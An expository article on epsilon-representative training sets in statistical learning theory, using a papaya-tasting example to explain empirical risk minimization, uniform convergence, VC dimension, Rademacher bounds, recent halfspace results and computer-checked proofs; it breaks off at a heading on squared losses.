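# Epsilon-representative training sets: the definition, the sample sizes, and what changes with the loss or the distribution

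## What it means for a training set to be epsilon-representative

In statistical learning theory, a training set is epsilon-representative if, for every prediction rule under consideration, the rule's average error on the training set is within a small number, epsilon, of its average error on fresh cases from the same source. This property justifies the common machine learning practice of trying many rules on the training set and keeping the one that does best. The idea goes back at least to *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971), which observed that many applications call for judging a whole class of events "from one and the same sample".

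### Examples, rules and risks

The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the subject with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never tasted papaya and wants to predict from a fruit's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. Softness alone, scored from 0 to 10, is enough to show all the basic concepts.

An example z is one case together with its answer. Here it is a pair (x, y), where x is the softness of a papaya and y is whether it was tasty. The domain Z is the set of all possible examples. Despite its name, a training set S is a finite sequence of examples z_1, ..., z_m, so two tasty papayas of softness 6 count as two examples.

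A prediction rule h turns x into a guess about y, for instance "tasty if the softness is at least 5". Before looking at any data, the learner chooses a set of rules to consider, called the hypothesis class H. Suppose the newcomer considers just three rules, named rule 4, rule 5 and rule 7, which predict that a papaya is tasty if its softness is at least 4, 5 or 7 respectively.

The loss l(h, z) is a number that measures how badly rule h does on example z. For yes-or-no questions, the usual choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one. Someone predicting a baby's birth weight from ultrasound measurements might instead use the squared difference between the predicted and actual weights. Losses lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

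The last element is the distribution D, which assigns a probability to every possible example and so describes the island's papayas. It covers the answers as well as the softness scores, since two equally soft papayas can taste different. The newcomer does not know D and sees only the papayas in S.

Suppose that the newcomer buys and tastes 100 papayas, and that the island and the sample look like this (the figures are invented):

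| Softness | Island: tasty | Island: not tasty | Sample: tasty | Sample: not tasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 4 | 6% | 30% | 6 | 30 |
| 4 to just under 5 | 7% | 3% | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to just under 7 | 20% | 4% | 21 | 4 |
| 7 or more | 23% | 7% | 22 | 7 |

The true risk L_D(h) is the expected loss of h on an example drawn from D. Under the 0-1 loss it is simply the probability of a wrong guess. Rule 4 goes wrong on the tasty papayas below softness 4, which make up 6% of the island's fruit, and on the bad ones from 4 upwards, which make up 3 + 4 + 7 = 14%. Its true risk is therefore 0.20. The empirical risk L_S(h) is the average loss of h over the training set:

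L_S(h) = (l(h, z_1) + ... + l(h, z_m)) / m

In the sample rule 4 makes 6 + 6 + 4 + 7 = 23 mistakes in 100, so its empirical risk is 0.23. The same counting for the other rules gives:

| Rule | True risk | Empirical risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 4 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Rule 5 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Rule 7 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

A learner wants the rule with the smallest true risk but can compute only empirical risks, so the natural approach is to choose a rule in H with the smallest empirical risk. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik made this a general principle, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), and pointed out that classical methods such as least squares are instances of it. We write h_S for the rule that ERM returns on S. If several rules tie, h_S can be any of them.

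Here ERM returns rule 5, with 21 mistakes on the sample, although rule 4 is better on the island. The two rules disagree only about papayas with a softness between 4 and 5. On the island, 7 in 10 of those are tasty, but only four of the ten that the newcomer happened to buy were.

### The definition and its four inputs

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's Definition 4.1 runs as follows. A training set S is epsilon-representative, with respect to a domain Z, a hypothesis class H, a loss l and a distribution D, if for every h in H

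|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| ≤ epsilon.

The largest gap in the table is 0.03, so the newcomer's 100 papayas are 0.03-representative. They are also 0.05-representative, since a looser tolerance is easier to meet, but not 0.02-representative.

Whether a list of papayas is epsilon-representative depends on all four inputs, and the hypothesis class shows this most clearly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that memorizes the training data. It repeats the recorded answer for any input in S and answers "not tasty" to everything else. If the newcomer measures softness so finely that no two papayas ever have the same score, this rule makes no mistakes on the sample. But it rejects practically every papaya on the island, so it is wrong about the tasty ones, which are 56% of the total. Adding this rule to H raises the largest gap between sample error and true error from 0.03 to 0.56, though the papayas,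 the loss and the island are unchanged. Removing rules can never make the list less representative, because the condition then has fewer gaps to cover.

Changing the distribution, for example to fruit from a neighbouring island, can change the true risks but not the empirical risks on a given training set, while changing the loss can change both. The domain determines what counts as an example. If the examples record only softness, a rule that uses colour has no empirical risk on them.

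Researchers often name only the inputs to the definition that vary in their problem. In *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane*, Eden, Glinskih and Raskhodnikova (2025) design fast algorithms for learning geometric shapes from labelled points. They call a sample representative for a class with respect to a distribution, without naming the loss, because they use the 0-1 loss throughout. Choosing the class carefully can also help, as in one of their proofs. The class of all convex regions of a square is too rich for the standard guarantees, but they show that the regions their algorithm compares very probably have few corners. They then need a sample that is representative only for convex regions with that few corners.

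### Why the condition covers every rule at once

The definition covers every rule in the class because the learner chooses its rule by looking at the training set. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) explains that the losses of a rule fixed in advance are independent across randomly drawn examples, so their average converges to the true risk by the law of large numbers. It also notes that the rule ERM returns depends on all the examples together, so its losses on those examples are not independent and the same argument does not apply.

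The empirical risk of the chosen rule also tends to be too low, because among rules of similar quality ERM favors those whose mistakes the sample happens to undercount, as it undercounts those of rule 5. One inaccurate empirical risk can be enough to spoil the choice. If rule 7 had made only 10 mistakes in the sample, ERM would have returned it, with its true risk of 0.40, however accurate the empirical risks of rules 4 and 5 were. Definition 4.1 prevents this by requiring the empirical risk to be accurate for every rule in H, and therefore for whichever rule the learner picks.

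### The guarantee for ERM

What the learner gets in return is Lemma 4.2 of the textbook. If S is (epsilon/2)-representative, then any rule h_S that ERM returns satisfies

L_D(h_S) ≤ L_D(h) + epsilon for every h in H,

and so its true risk is within epsilon of the best in the class. The proof is one chain of inequalities, which holds for any h in H:

L_D(h_S) ≤ L_S(h_S) + epsilon/2 ≤ L_S(h) + epsilon/2 ≤ L_D(h) + epsilon/2 + epsilon/2 = L_D(h) + epsilon

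- L_D(h_S) ≤ L_S(h_S) + epsilon/2. The rule h_S is a member of H, so its true risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most epsilon/2. This step relies on the condition covering every rule, since nobody knows beforehand which one h_S will be.
- L_S(h_S) ≤ L_S(h). This is what ERM means: no rule in H has a smaller empirical risk than h_S. Representativeness plays no part in it.
- L_S(h) ≤ L_D(h) + epsilon/2. The definition applies again, this time to the competitor h and in the opposite direction: the sample cannot make h look worse than it is by more than epsilon/2.

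Since h was arbitrary, it can be the best rule in the class, and the lemma follows.

With the papayas, epsilon/2 is 0.03, so the lemma guarantees an excess of at most 0.06 over the best rule. The actual excess of rule 5 over rule 4 is 0.24 - 0.20 = 0.04. The course notes *Statistical Learning Theory* (Sutherland, 2024) split the excess into the same steps as an exact sum, which shows why it is 0.02 below the bound. Rule 5's loss on the sample is 0.03 lower than its true loss, and rule 4's is 0.03 higher. These differences add up to 0.06, and subtracting the 0.02 by which rule 5 beat rule 4 on the sample leaves 0.04.

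The excess risk can reach the bound of 2ε only when the rule ERM returns and the best rule have the same empirical risk. For example, suppose a class has two rules with true risks of 0.20 and 0.26, and both have an empirical risk of 0.23. The training set is 0.03-representative, and ERM may return either rule. If it returns the worse one, the excess risk is exactly 0.06, so the factor of two in the bound cannot be reduced.

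The lemma also limits which mistakes ERM can make. On a 0.03-representative set, the empirical risk of rule 7 is at least 0.37 and that of rule 4 is at most 0.23, so ERM cannot choose rule 7. It can choose a worse rule over a better one only if their true risks differ by at most 0.06.

Sutherland notes that the theory also extends to approximate minimizers. This extension is useful because an infinite class may contain no rule with the smallest empirical risk, only rules whose empirical risks get arbitrarily close to a lower limit. If the learner picks a rule whose empirical risk is within t of that limit, the middle inequality loosens by t and the final bound becomes epsilon + t.

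The converse of the lemma is false, because ERM can do well on a set that is far from representative. If rule 7 had made 70 mistakes on the sample instead of 38, it would have looked far worse than it is, and the set would be no better than 0.30-representative. ERM would still return rule 5, with the same excess of 0.04. In some problems, learning succeeds even though no sample size makes a representative set likely.

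### What the property does not promise

Neither the definition nor the lemma guarantees that H contains a good rule. Suppose the newcomer had considered only rule 7. The sample is 0.02-representative for this one-rule class, and ERM returns rule 7, with zero excess error over the best rule in the class. But the newcomer is still wrong about 40% of papayas, only slightly better than calling every papaya tasty, which is wrong about 44%.

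Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the true risk of h_S into two parts. The approximation error is the smallest true risk in H, and the estimation error is the amount by which the true risk of h_S exceeds it. For the three rules these are 0.20 and 0.04. A representative set limits the estimation error but doesn't affect the approximation error. In the papaya example, no rule that uses only the four softness bands can have a true risk below 0.20, because rule 4 already predicts the more common taste in every band. To get below 0.20, the newcomer would have to record more about each papaya, perhaps its colour, and consider a larger class of rules, for which a sample of the same size may no longer be representative. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls such guarantees model-relative because they compare a learner with the best rule in its own class.

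The everyday sense of "representative sample" is different again. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, review several meanings of the phrase, including a miniature of the population and a sample with something from every part of it. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find that the idea of a miniature rests on an ideal they consider impossible to reach, a proportionate match on every variable at once. Epsilon-representativeness requires much less, a match within epsilon on one number for each rule in H. The newcomer's sample is a poor miniature of the island's papayas between softness 4 and 5, since six in ten are bad in the sample and three in ten on the island, but it is still 0.03-representative.

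A newcomer who samples an island's papayas can't tell from the sample alone whether it is epsilon-representative, because the newcomer doesn't know the percentages for the whole island. The definition doesn't depend on how the papayas were chosen, so a hand-picked sample can satisfy it and a random one can fail. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of an island where 70% of papayas are tasty and a visitor who, by bad luck, tastes only bad ones. Random sampling can't rule out such draws, but a large enough sample can make them rare. If a sample size that depends only on epsilon and the acceptable probability of a bad draw is large enough for every distribution D, the class H has the uniform convergence property for the loss.

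## How many random examples are enough

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define the uniform convergence property in Definition 4.3. A hypothesis class H has the property, for a domain Z and a loss l, if there is a function m_H(epsilon, delta) such that, for every epsilon and delta between 0 and 1 and every distribution D over Z, a sample of at least m_H(epsilon, delta) independent draws from D is epsilon-representative with probability at least 1 - delta.

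The learner accepts a chance delta of a bad draw. "Uniform" means that one sample size has to work for every rule in H and every distribution. The learner usually doesn't know D, but sometimes knows part of it. Eden and colleagues work with points that fall evenly over a square, and they also define uniform convergence for a single distribution, which is a weaker condition.

ERM comes within epsilon of the best rule whenever the training set is (epsilon/2)-representative. So m_H(epsilon/2, delta) examples are enough for ERM to succeed with probability at least 1 - delta.

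### Finite classes

For one rule h, fixed before the draw, the law of large numbers ensures that L_S(h) approaches L_D(h) as m grows, but it doesn't give the speed. Hoeffding's inequality does. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, then

P( |L_S(h) - L_D(h)| > epsilon ) ≤ 2 exp(-2 m epsilon^2).

For epsilon = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.27 with 100 examples and less than 0.0001 with 500.

To cover all the rules in H, the proof uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that some rule in H has a gap larger than epsilon is therefore at most 2|H| exp(-2 m epsilon^2), where |H| is the number of rules. Setting this to delta and solving for m gives

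m ≥ ln(2|H| / delta) / (2 epsilon^2).

With 1,000 rules, epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, the formula gives 2,442 examples. For ERM to come within 0.05 of the best rule, the sample has to be 0.025-representative, which takes 9,765 examples, four times as many.

The number of rules and the failure probability delta affect the sample size only through a logarithm, so changing them has a relatively small effect. At the same settings, a single rule needs 1,060 examples and a million rules need 3,823. Reducing delta from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the figure for 1,000 rules to 2,902. The sample size is more sensitive to epsilon because it is proportional to 1/epsilon².

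The formula gives a loose bound. For the newcomer's three rules, 100 papayas and delta = 0.05, it guarantees only that the sample is 0.155-representative, but the largest gap was actually 0.03. A guarantee of 0.03 would take 2,660 papayas. The bound is loose partly because it has to hold for the worst distribution, and partly because the union bound adds up the failure probabilities as if two rules never failed on the same sample. Rules 4 and 5 disagree about only 10% of the island's papayas, so when a sample's error rate is far off for one, it is usually far off for the other too.

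If the loss ranges from a to b instead of from 0 to 1, the required sample size is multiplied by (b - a)^2. Suppose that predictions of birth weight are never off by more than 2 kilograms. The squared error then lies between 0 and 4, and 1,000 rules with epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01 need 39,060 examples instead of 2,442. Raising epsilon to 0.2 brings the requirement back to 2,442, because the sample size depends on the ratio of epsilon to the range.

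### Why the class has to come before the data

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a rule that doesn't depend on the sample, and the union bound extends it to a class only if the class doesn't depend on the sample either. This condition is easy to break without noticing.

Suppose that 1,000 rules each classify papayas by tossing a coin, so each has a true risk of 0.5. On a sample of 100 papayas, the luckiest rule will typically make about 34 mistakes. Someone who discards the other 999 after seeing the results and applies the formula with |H| = 1 and delta = 0.05 gets a margin of 0.136 and wrongly concludes that the remaining rule has a true risk of at most 0.476. With |H| = 1,000, the margin is 0.23 and the interval extends to 0.57, so it includes the true risk of 0.5. The class has to contain every rule that the data could have led the learner to choose, not just the one chosen. *When Is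 Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) includes the same warning about Hoeffding's bound for a fixed classifier. The bound is not automatically a guarantee when the same sample is used to fit and evaluate the classifier, so the paper uses it only as a diagnostic and checks by simulation how often it holds.

A held-out set avoids the problem. This is a second random sample, which plays no part in building the models. However the models came about, they are finished before anyone looks at the held-out examples, so with respect to those examples they are a fixed, finite class. Comparing 20 finished models to within 0.02, with delta = 0.05, takes

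ln(2 × 20 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.02^2) = 8,356

held-out examples. A single model would take 4,612. The models can be as complicated as their builders like, since the formula depends only on how many there are. Choosing the model with the fewest held-out mistakes is just ERM over a class of 20 rules, so the chosen model's true risk is within 0.04 of the best of the 20.

The protection ends once the held-out results influence a new model. If the builders study the 20 scores and design a 21st model in response, that model depends on the held-out examples and the calculation for 20 doesn't cover it. The winning model's score is also slightly optimistic, like the empirical risk of any rule that ERM picks. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe the usual remedy of dividing the data into three parts, one for training, one for choosing between models, and a test set for measuring the final choice. This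 leaves less data for training.

### Counting patterns instead of rules

Most classes used in practice are infinite, and the formula with ln |H| gives no finite sample size for them. For the papayas, the natural class contains every rule of the form "tasty if the softness is at least theta", where theta can be any number.

One way to apply the finite-class formula here is to count only the rules a computer can store, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the discretization trick. If the computer stores theta in 64 bits, there are at most 2^64 rules, and the formula gives 9,932 examples for epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01. A rule with d stored numbers belongs to a class of at most 2^(64d) rules, so the sample size grows roughly in proportion to d. This is a useful rough estimate, but it depends on the computer. Storing theta in 32 bits reduces the answer to 5,496, although the rules are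 the same for practical purposes.

A better approach is to count the different ways the rules can label the data. Suppose that 100 papayas all differ in softness. There are 2^100 ways to label them tasty or not, but the infinitely many threshold rules produce only 101 of these labelings, because any rule that labels one papaya tasty also labels all the softer ones tasty.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how rich the patterns can be. A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can produce every possible labelling of that set, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single papaya. They shatter no pair, since no threshold can label the firmer papaya tasty and the softer one not, so their VC dimension is 1. Some other classes of rules for yes-or-no questions are:

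| Class | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 |
| Intervals on a line | 2 |
| Rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes | 4 |
| Halfspaces (one side of a line, plane or hyperplane) in d dimensions | d + 1 |
| Convex polygons with k corners | 2k + 1 |
| All convex regions of the plane | infinite |

Convex regions have infinite VC dimension because they can shatter any number of points on a circle. For any subset of the points, the polygon with its corners at those points contains none of the other points.

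The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class built from a sine wave that has one adjustable parameter, the frequency, and an infinite VC dimension. A finite class H has a VC dimension of at most log2 |H|, so at most 9 for 1,000 rules, and it can be far lower.

If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size works for every distribution. For any m, the class shatters some set of 2m inputs. Let D be uniform over these inputs, with a fixed label for each. A sample of m examples includes at most half of them, and some rule in the class is right on every input in the sample and wrong on every other input in the set. Its empirical risk is 0 and its true risk is at least 0.5.

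If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the number of different labellings the class can produce on m inputs grows at most polynomially in m. Sauer's lemma bounds it by (em/d)^d once m exceeds d + 1. The total number of possible labellings, by contrast, doubles with each new input. For halfspaces in the plane, where d = 3, a slightly sharper form of the lemma gives at most 167 million labellings of 1,000 points, out of about 10^301 possible.

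These ideas grew out of a result from the 1930s, when Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved that the fraction of a random sample lying at or below t converges to the true probability for all values of t at once. In modern terms this is uniform convergence for thresholds, and learning theorists still call any class with the uniform convergence property a Glivenko-Cantelli class. In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended the theorem, as Sterkenburg notes, from thresholds to general families of events, and showed how the VC dimension governs the convergence. Sauer's lemma was proved independently by Norbert Sauer, in answer to a problem of Paul Erdős; by Saharon Shelah and Micha Perles, for use in logic; and by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, for statistics. According to a story that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David repeat from Gil Kalai, Perles later forgot the proof and proved the lemma again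 when a colleague asked about it.

### The ghost sample

Sauer's lemma does not finish the proof. It bounds the number of patterns on a finite set of inputs, but the true risk L_D(h) depends on the whole distribution, so two rules can agree on every example in S and have different true risks. The standard proof therefore replaces the true risk with a quantity that depends on only finitely many examples.

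A ghost sample S' is a second set of m further draws from D that the learner never collects. The true risk L_D(h) of a rule h is the expected value of its average loss on S', L_S'(h). So the largest gap between L_S(h) and L_D(h), averaged over random samples, is no bigger than the average of the largest gap between L_S(h) and L_S'(h). This second gap depends only on the 2m examples in S and S', on which the class can produce only a limited number of patterns.

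The next step is symmetrization. The i-th example in S and the i-th example in S' are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging them changes no probabilities. We can therefore toss a fair coin for each i and swap the two examples if it lands heads. With the 2m examples held fixed, only the coin tosses are random. For any one pattern of losses, the difference between the two averages is then an average of m independent values, each between -1 and 1 with expected value zero. Hoeffding's inequality, with a range of 2, bounds the probability of a difference larger than r by 2 exp(-m r^2 / 2). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David print exp(-2 m r^2) here, which would be right for a range of 1. The slip affects the constants in their theorem but not the rate.

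The union bound then covers the patterns instead of the rules. By Sauer's lemma there are at most (2em/d)^d patterns, and the exponential in Hoeffding's inequality shrinks much faster than this number grows. So every class with a finite VC dimension has the uniform convergence property for the 0-1 loss.

### Estimating representativeness from the sample

The VC dimension ignores the actual data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also describe a way to estimate from S itself how representative S is. Split the sample at random into two halves and look for the rule whose average loss differs most between them. If some rule in H does far better on one half than on the other, samples of this size are too small to measure the rules in H reliably. Averaging over all the ways of splitting the data leads to the Rademacher complexity:

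R(S) = (1/m) E[ max over h in H of ( s_1 l(h, z_1) + ... + s_m l(h, z_m) ) ].

Here s_1, ..., s_m are independent random signs, each equally likely to be +1 or -1, and E is the average over them. If H contains a single rule, the signs cancel on average and R(S) = 0. If the rules in H can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s as their losses on S, then some rule has a loss of 1 exactly where the sign is +1, and R(S) = 1/2. For other classes with the 0-1 loss, R(S) is between 0 and 1/2.

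With probability at least 1 - delta, every rule h in H satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + 2 R(S) + 4 sqrt( 2 ln(4/delta) / m ).

The proof first uses a ghost sample to bound the largest gap L_D(h) − L_S(h) over all h in the class. Averaged over samples, this gap is at most twice the average Rademacher complexity. Replacing any one example changes the gap by at most 1/m, so by McDiarmid's inequality it is very likely to be close to its average.

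The bound lets S be used both to choose a rule and to judge it, but H must still be fixed in advance. The bound can also be loose. With 10,000 examples and delta = 0.01, the last term alone is 0.14. Its advantage is that R(S) can be small even for classes with a huge VC dimension. For example, linear predictors multiply each input coordinate by a weight and add up the results. If the weight vector and the inputs all have length at most 1, the Rademacher complexity of the predictions is at most 1/sqrt(m), however many coordinates there are. Going from predictions to losses also takes the contraction lemma, which belongs in the discussion of changes to the loss.

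### The rate and its lower bound

For the 0-1 loss, the answer to the question in this section's title is known up to constants. There are fixed numbers C_1 and C_2 such that any class with VC dimension d satisfies

C_1 (d + ln(1/delta)) / epsilon^2 ≤ m_H(epsilon, delta) ≤ C_2 (d + ln(1/delta)) / epsilon^2.

With m examples, the largest gap is typically of order sqrt(d/m). The ghost-sample argument above gives this with an extra logarithm of m. A finer technique, chaining, removes the logarithm by approximating the class with a series of finite classes, each more detailed than the last. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) uses a 1994 theorem of Michel Talagrand to show that the expected excess error of ERM is at most of order sqrt(d/m), with no logarithm.

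The lower bound comes from a family of problems in which D is uniform over d inputs that the class shatters. At each input, one of the two labels has probability 1/2 + 4 epsilon, and the learner doesn't know which. The best rule in the class gives the likelier label at every input. A learner can do no better than take the majority label at each input, and with m examples it sees only about m/d labels there. Detecting a bias of this size takes on the order of 1/epsilon^2 labels per input, or d/epsilon^2 in all. With fewer than d / (512 epsilon^2) examples, for every learner there is some choice of biases for which its error exceeds that of the best rule by at least epsilon with probability at least 1/8. (The heading of the textbook's proof gives the bound as 8d/epsilon^2, but the argument yields d / (512 epsilon^2).) Since ERM succeeds on a representative set, getting such a set must also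 take on the order of d/epsilon^2 examples.

The two bounds have the same form but give very different numbers. For d = 100 and epsilon = 0.05, the lower bound is about 78 examples, while the textbook's explicit upper bound, with delta = 0.01, guarantees that ERM comes within 0.05 of the best rule after about 18 million. Even for d = 1, the upper bound requires about 71,000 examples to guarantee a 0.05-representative sample, seven times as many as the discretization trick requires for a threshold stored in 64 bits.

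*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* gives formulas that show how much the error margin grows when a bound must hold for the whole class. With 1,000 examples and delta = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.039 to the empirical risk of a single classifier fixed in advance. The uniform version for linear classifiers with two inputs adds 0.46. Much of this margin comes from looseness in the proofs, some of which is avoidable. *A Refinement of Vapnik--Chervonenkis' Theorem* (2026) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a normal approximation and obtains better constants for moderate deviations. These formulas are most useful for showing how the required sample size depends on d, epsilon and delta. A held-out set is a much better way to measure a particular model.

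### When the empirical risk is small

It is easier to estimate the risk of a rule that is almost always right than of one that is wrong half the time, because the 0-1 loss of a rule with true risk p has variance p(1 - p), which is close to zero when p is. Hoeffding's inequality does not use this variance.

Fewer examples are enough if the guarantee only has to cover rules that make no mistakes on the sample. If a rule has a true risk above epsilon, the chance that it gets all m examples right is at most (1 - epsilon)^m, which is less than exp(-epsilon m). By the union bound, ln(|H|/delta)/epsilon examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 - delta, that every rule with no mistakes on the sample has a true risk of at most epsilon. For 1,000 rules, epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, that is 231 examples, compared with 2,442 to guarantee an epsilon-representative sample.

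First-order bounds cover this case and everything between it and the general one. A version that Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, derive from earlier work holds for any class of VC dimension d. With probability at least 1 - delta, every rule h satisfies

|L_D(h) - L_S(h)| ≤ c × [ sqrt( L_S(h) × (d ln(e / L_S(h)) + ln(1/delta)) / m ) + (d ln(m/d) + ln(1/delta)) / m ],

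where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. If L_S(h) is well above zero, the square root dominates and the bound behaves much like the general one. If L_S(h) = 0, the square root vanishes and the gap is of order d ln(m/d)/m. With d = 3 and 10,000 examples, and leaving out the constants and the terms in delta, the general rate is 0.017 and the first-order rate is 0.0024.

### Halfspaces: where the bound is tight

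The first-order bound contains two logarithms, ln(e / L_S(h)) and ln(m/d), which don't appear in the best lower bound that holds for every class. Earlier work had shown that both are necessary for one specially constructed class. In May 2026 Kontorovich and Larsen settled whether they are necessary for halfspaces, one of the oldest and most widely used classes in machine learning. A halfspace rule computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (the bias term) and answers "yes" or "no" according to the sign. In the plane, the points labeled "yes" lie on one side of a line, which has to pass through the origin if there is no bias term.

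With a bias term and two or more dimensions, both logarithms are necessary. The construction in the plane again uses points on a circle. The k points are evenly spaced, and the correct answer for all of them is "yes". A line can cut off any one point from the rest, so if the sample misses a point, the rule that says "no" to that point alone makes no mistakes on the sample but has a true risk of 1/k. The logarithm arises for the same reason that completing a set of collectible cards takes so many packets. With 1,000 examples spread over 190 points, each point appears about five times on average, but the expected number of points that never appear is still about one. So there is a good chance that a rule with no mistakes on the sample has a true risk of 1/190, about five times the hoped-for 1/m. In d dimensions, the proof uses d/2 such circles, each with its own pair of coordinates, and cuts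 off a missing point on a constant fraction of them.

The logarithm in the square-root term is also necessary. The proof uses points that appear in the sample unusually rarely, rather than points that never appear. A rule that is wrong on exactly those points has a lower error on the sample than on the distribution.

For lines through the origin in the plane, only the direction of an input from the origin matters, so each rule amounts to choosing a semicircle of directions. Suppose that one of these rules, the target, gives the correct answers. As its semicircle turns clockwise, the set of directions where the turned rule is wrong grows, and each such set contains all the smaller ones. The sample therefore rules out every bad rule in the clockwise direction if it contains one example from the first of these sets to reach probability epsilon. The chance that it doesn't is at most (1 - epsilon)^m,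 and the same goes for turning anticlockwise. So, with probability at least 1 - delta, every rule with a perfect record on the sample has a true risk of at most ln(2/delta)/m. The factor ln m disappears because there are only two separate ways to be wrong, compared with k on the circle with a bias term.

When the rules do make mistakes on the sample, Kontorovich and Larsen sort them into bands by true risk, each covering risks up to twice its lower limit. Within a single band, the square-root term also loses its logarithm. Covering all the bands at once requires an extra ln ln m, and a matching lower bound shows that this is unavoidable. Kontorovich and Larsen believe this is the first proof that a guarantee for all levels of risk is looser than a guarantee for one. The difference is small, since ln ln m is only 2.6 for a million examples.

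The exception does not extend to three dimensions. A line with a bias term in the plane is equivalent to a plane through the origin in space with the third coordinate fixed at 1, so the lower bounds also apply to planes through the origin. For lines through the origin, the bound ln(2/delta)/m with epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01 gives a sample size of 106. With that many examples, the probability is at least 0.99 that every rule with no training errors has a true risk of at most 0.05. The other theorems leave their constants unspecified, so they show how the gap changes with m and d but don't give a sample size.

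### Computer-checked proofs

Several groups have recently checked these theorems with Lean 4, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code that a machine can check (*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, 2026).

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, formalized the proof of the Rademacher bound, which uses a ghost sample, symmetrization and McDiarmid's inequality. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalized sharper methods that use only the rules close to the best one instead of the whole class. Their library has about 30,000 lines and took roughly 500 hours of supervised work, in which the humans designed the proof strategies and an AI agent, Claude Code, wrote the formal proofs.

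The work has also exposed assumptions that textbooks leave out. The ghost-sample proof uses the probability that some rule in H does much worse on the ghost sample than on the training sample. When H is infinite, this event can be a union of uncountably many simpler events, and the rules of probability don't guarantee that such a union has a probability. Sonoda and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the losses vary continuously with the rule's parameters, so that a countable subset of the rules can stand in for the whole class.

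Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, found that when some rule in the class gives the correct labels, it is enough for the bad event to match a measurable event up to a set of probability zero. Gupta proved in Lean that this holds whenever the prediction is a measurable function of the input and the rule's parameters together, and constructed a class that meets this condition but fails the stricter one in earlier work.

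## Changing the loss

The newcomer's 100 papayas are 0.03-representative for the 0-1 loss, which counts all mistakes equally. A fruit seller might weight mistakes differently, since selling a bad papaya can cost more than throwing away a good one. The seller then needs to know whether the same 100 papayas are still representative under the new loss, and how many papayas a fresh sample would need. These are separate questions, because a change of loss can leave the required sample size almost the same and still make a particular set unrepresentative. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) treats a learning task as a class of models paired with a loss function.

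The changes below all keep a loss that depends on one example at a time and weights every example equally. Losses on pairs of examples and losses that weight examples differently need separate treatment.

### What carries over for a fixed set

If we replace a loss l with l'(h, z) = a × l(h, z) + b for fixed numbers a and b, then b cancels when we subtract the true risk from the empirical risk, and the gap is |a| times the old one. An ε-representative sample is therefore |a|ε-representative under the new loss. At 3 dollars per mistake, the newcomer's sample is 0.09-representative. As before, dropping rules from H leaves a sample representative with the same ε.

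Suppose S is epsilon_1-representative for l_1 and epsilon_2-representative for l_2. Under the loss w_1 l_1 + w_2 l_2, the gap of each rule is w_1 times its gap under l_1 plus w_2 times its gap under l_2, so S is (|w_1| epsilon_1 + |w_2| epsilon_2)-representative for the combined loss.

Let l_1 be 1 when a rule accepts a bad papaya and l_2 be 1 when it rejects a good one. In the newcomer's table, the largest gap is 0.03 for each of these losses. If accepting a bad papaya costs the seller 3 and rejecting a good one costs 1, the loss is 3 l_1 + l_2, so the largest gap is at most 3 × 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.12. The actual largest gap is 0.09, for rule 4, which costs 0.48 per papaya on the island and 0.57 on the sample. These costs also make rule 5 the best of the three on the island, at 0.46 per papaya.

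A sample that is representative for the 0-1 loss, l_1 + l_2, may not be representative for the seller's loss, because estimation errors in l_1 and l_2 can cancel in the sum. For example, a rule might wrongly accept 10% of the island's papayas and wrongly reject another 10%. If it wrongly accepts 20 papayas in a sample of 100 and wrongly rejects none, its error rate is 0.20 on both the island and the sample. At the seller's prices, its average loss is 0.40 on the island and 0.60 on the sample.

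A training set that is epsilon-representative for H is also epsilon-representative for every randomized mixture of rules in H, even though there are infinitely many mixtures. The expected loss of a mixture is the weighted average of its rules' losses. For example, if a randomized rule uses rule 4 with probability 0.7 and rule 5 otherwise, its expected loss is 0.7 times the loss of rule 4 plus 0.3 times the loss of rule 5. This argument does not apply to a majority vote of several rules, because its loss on an example is not an average of its members' losses.

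### Squaring the loss can break a representative set

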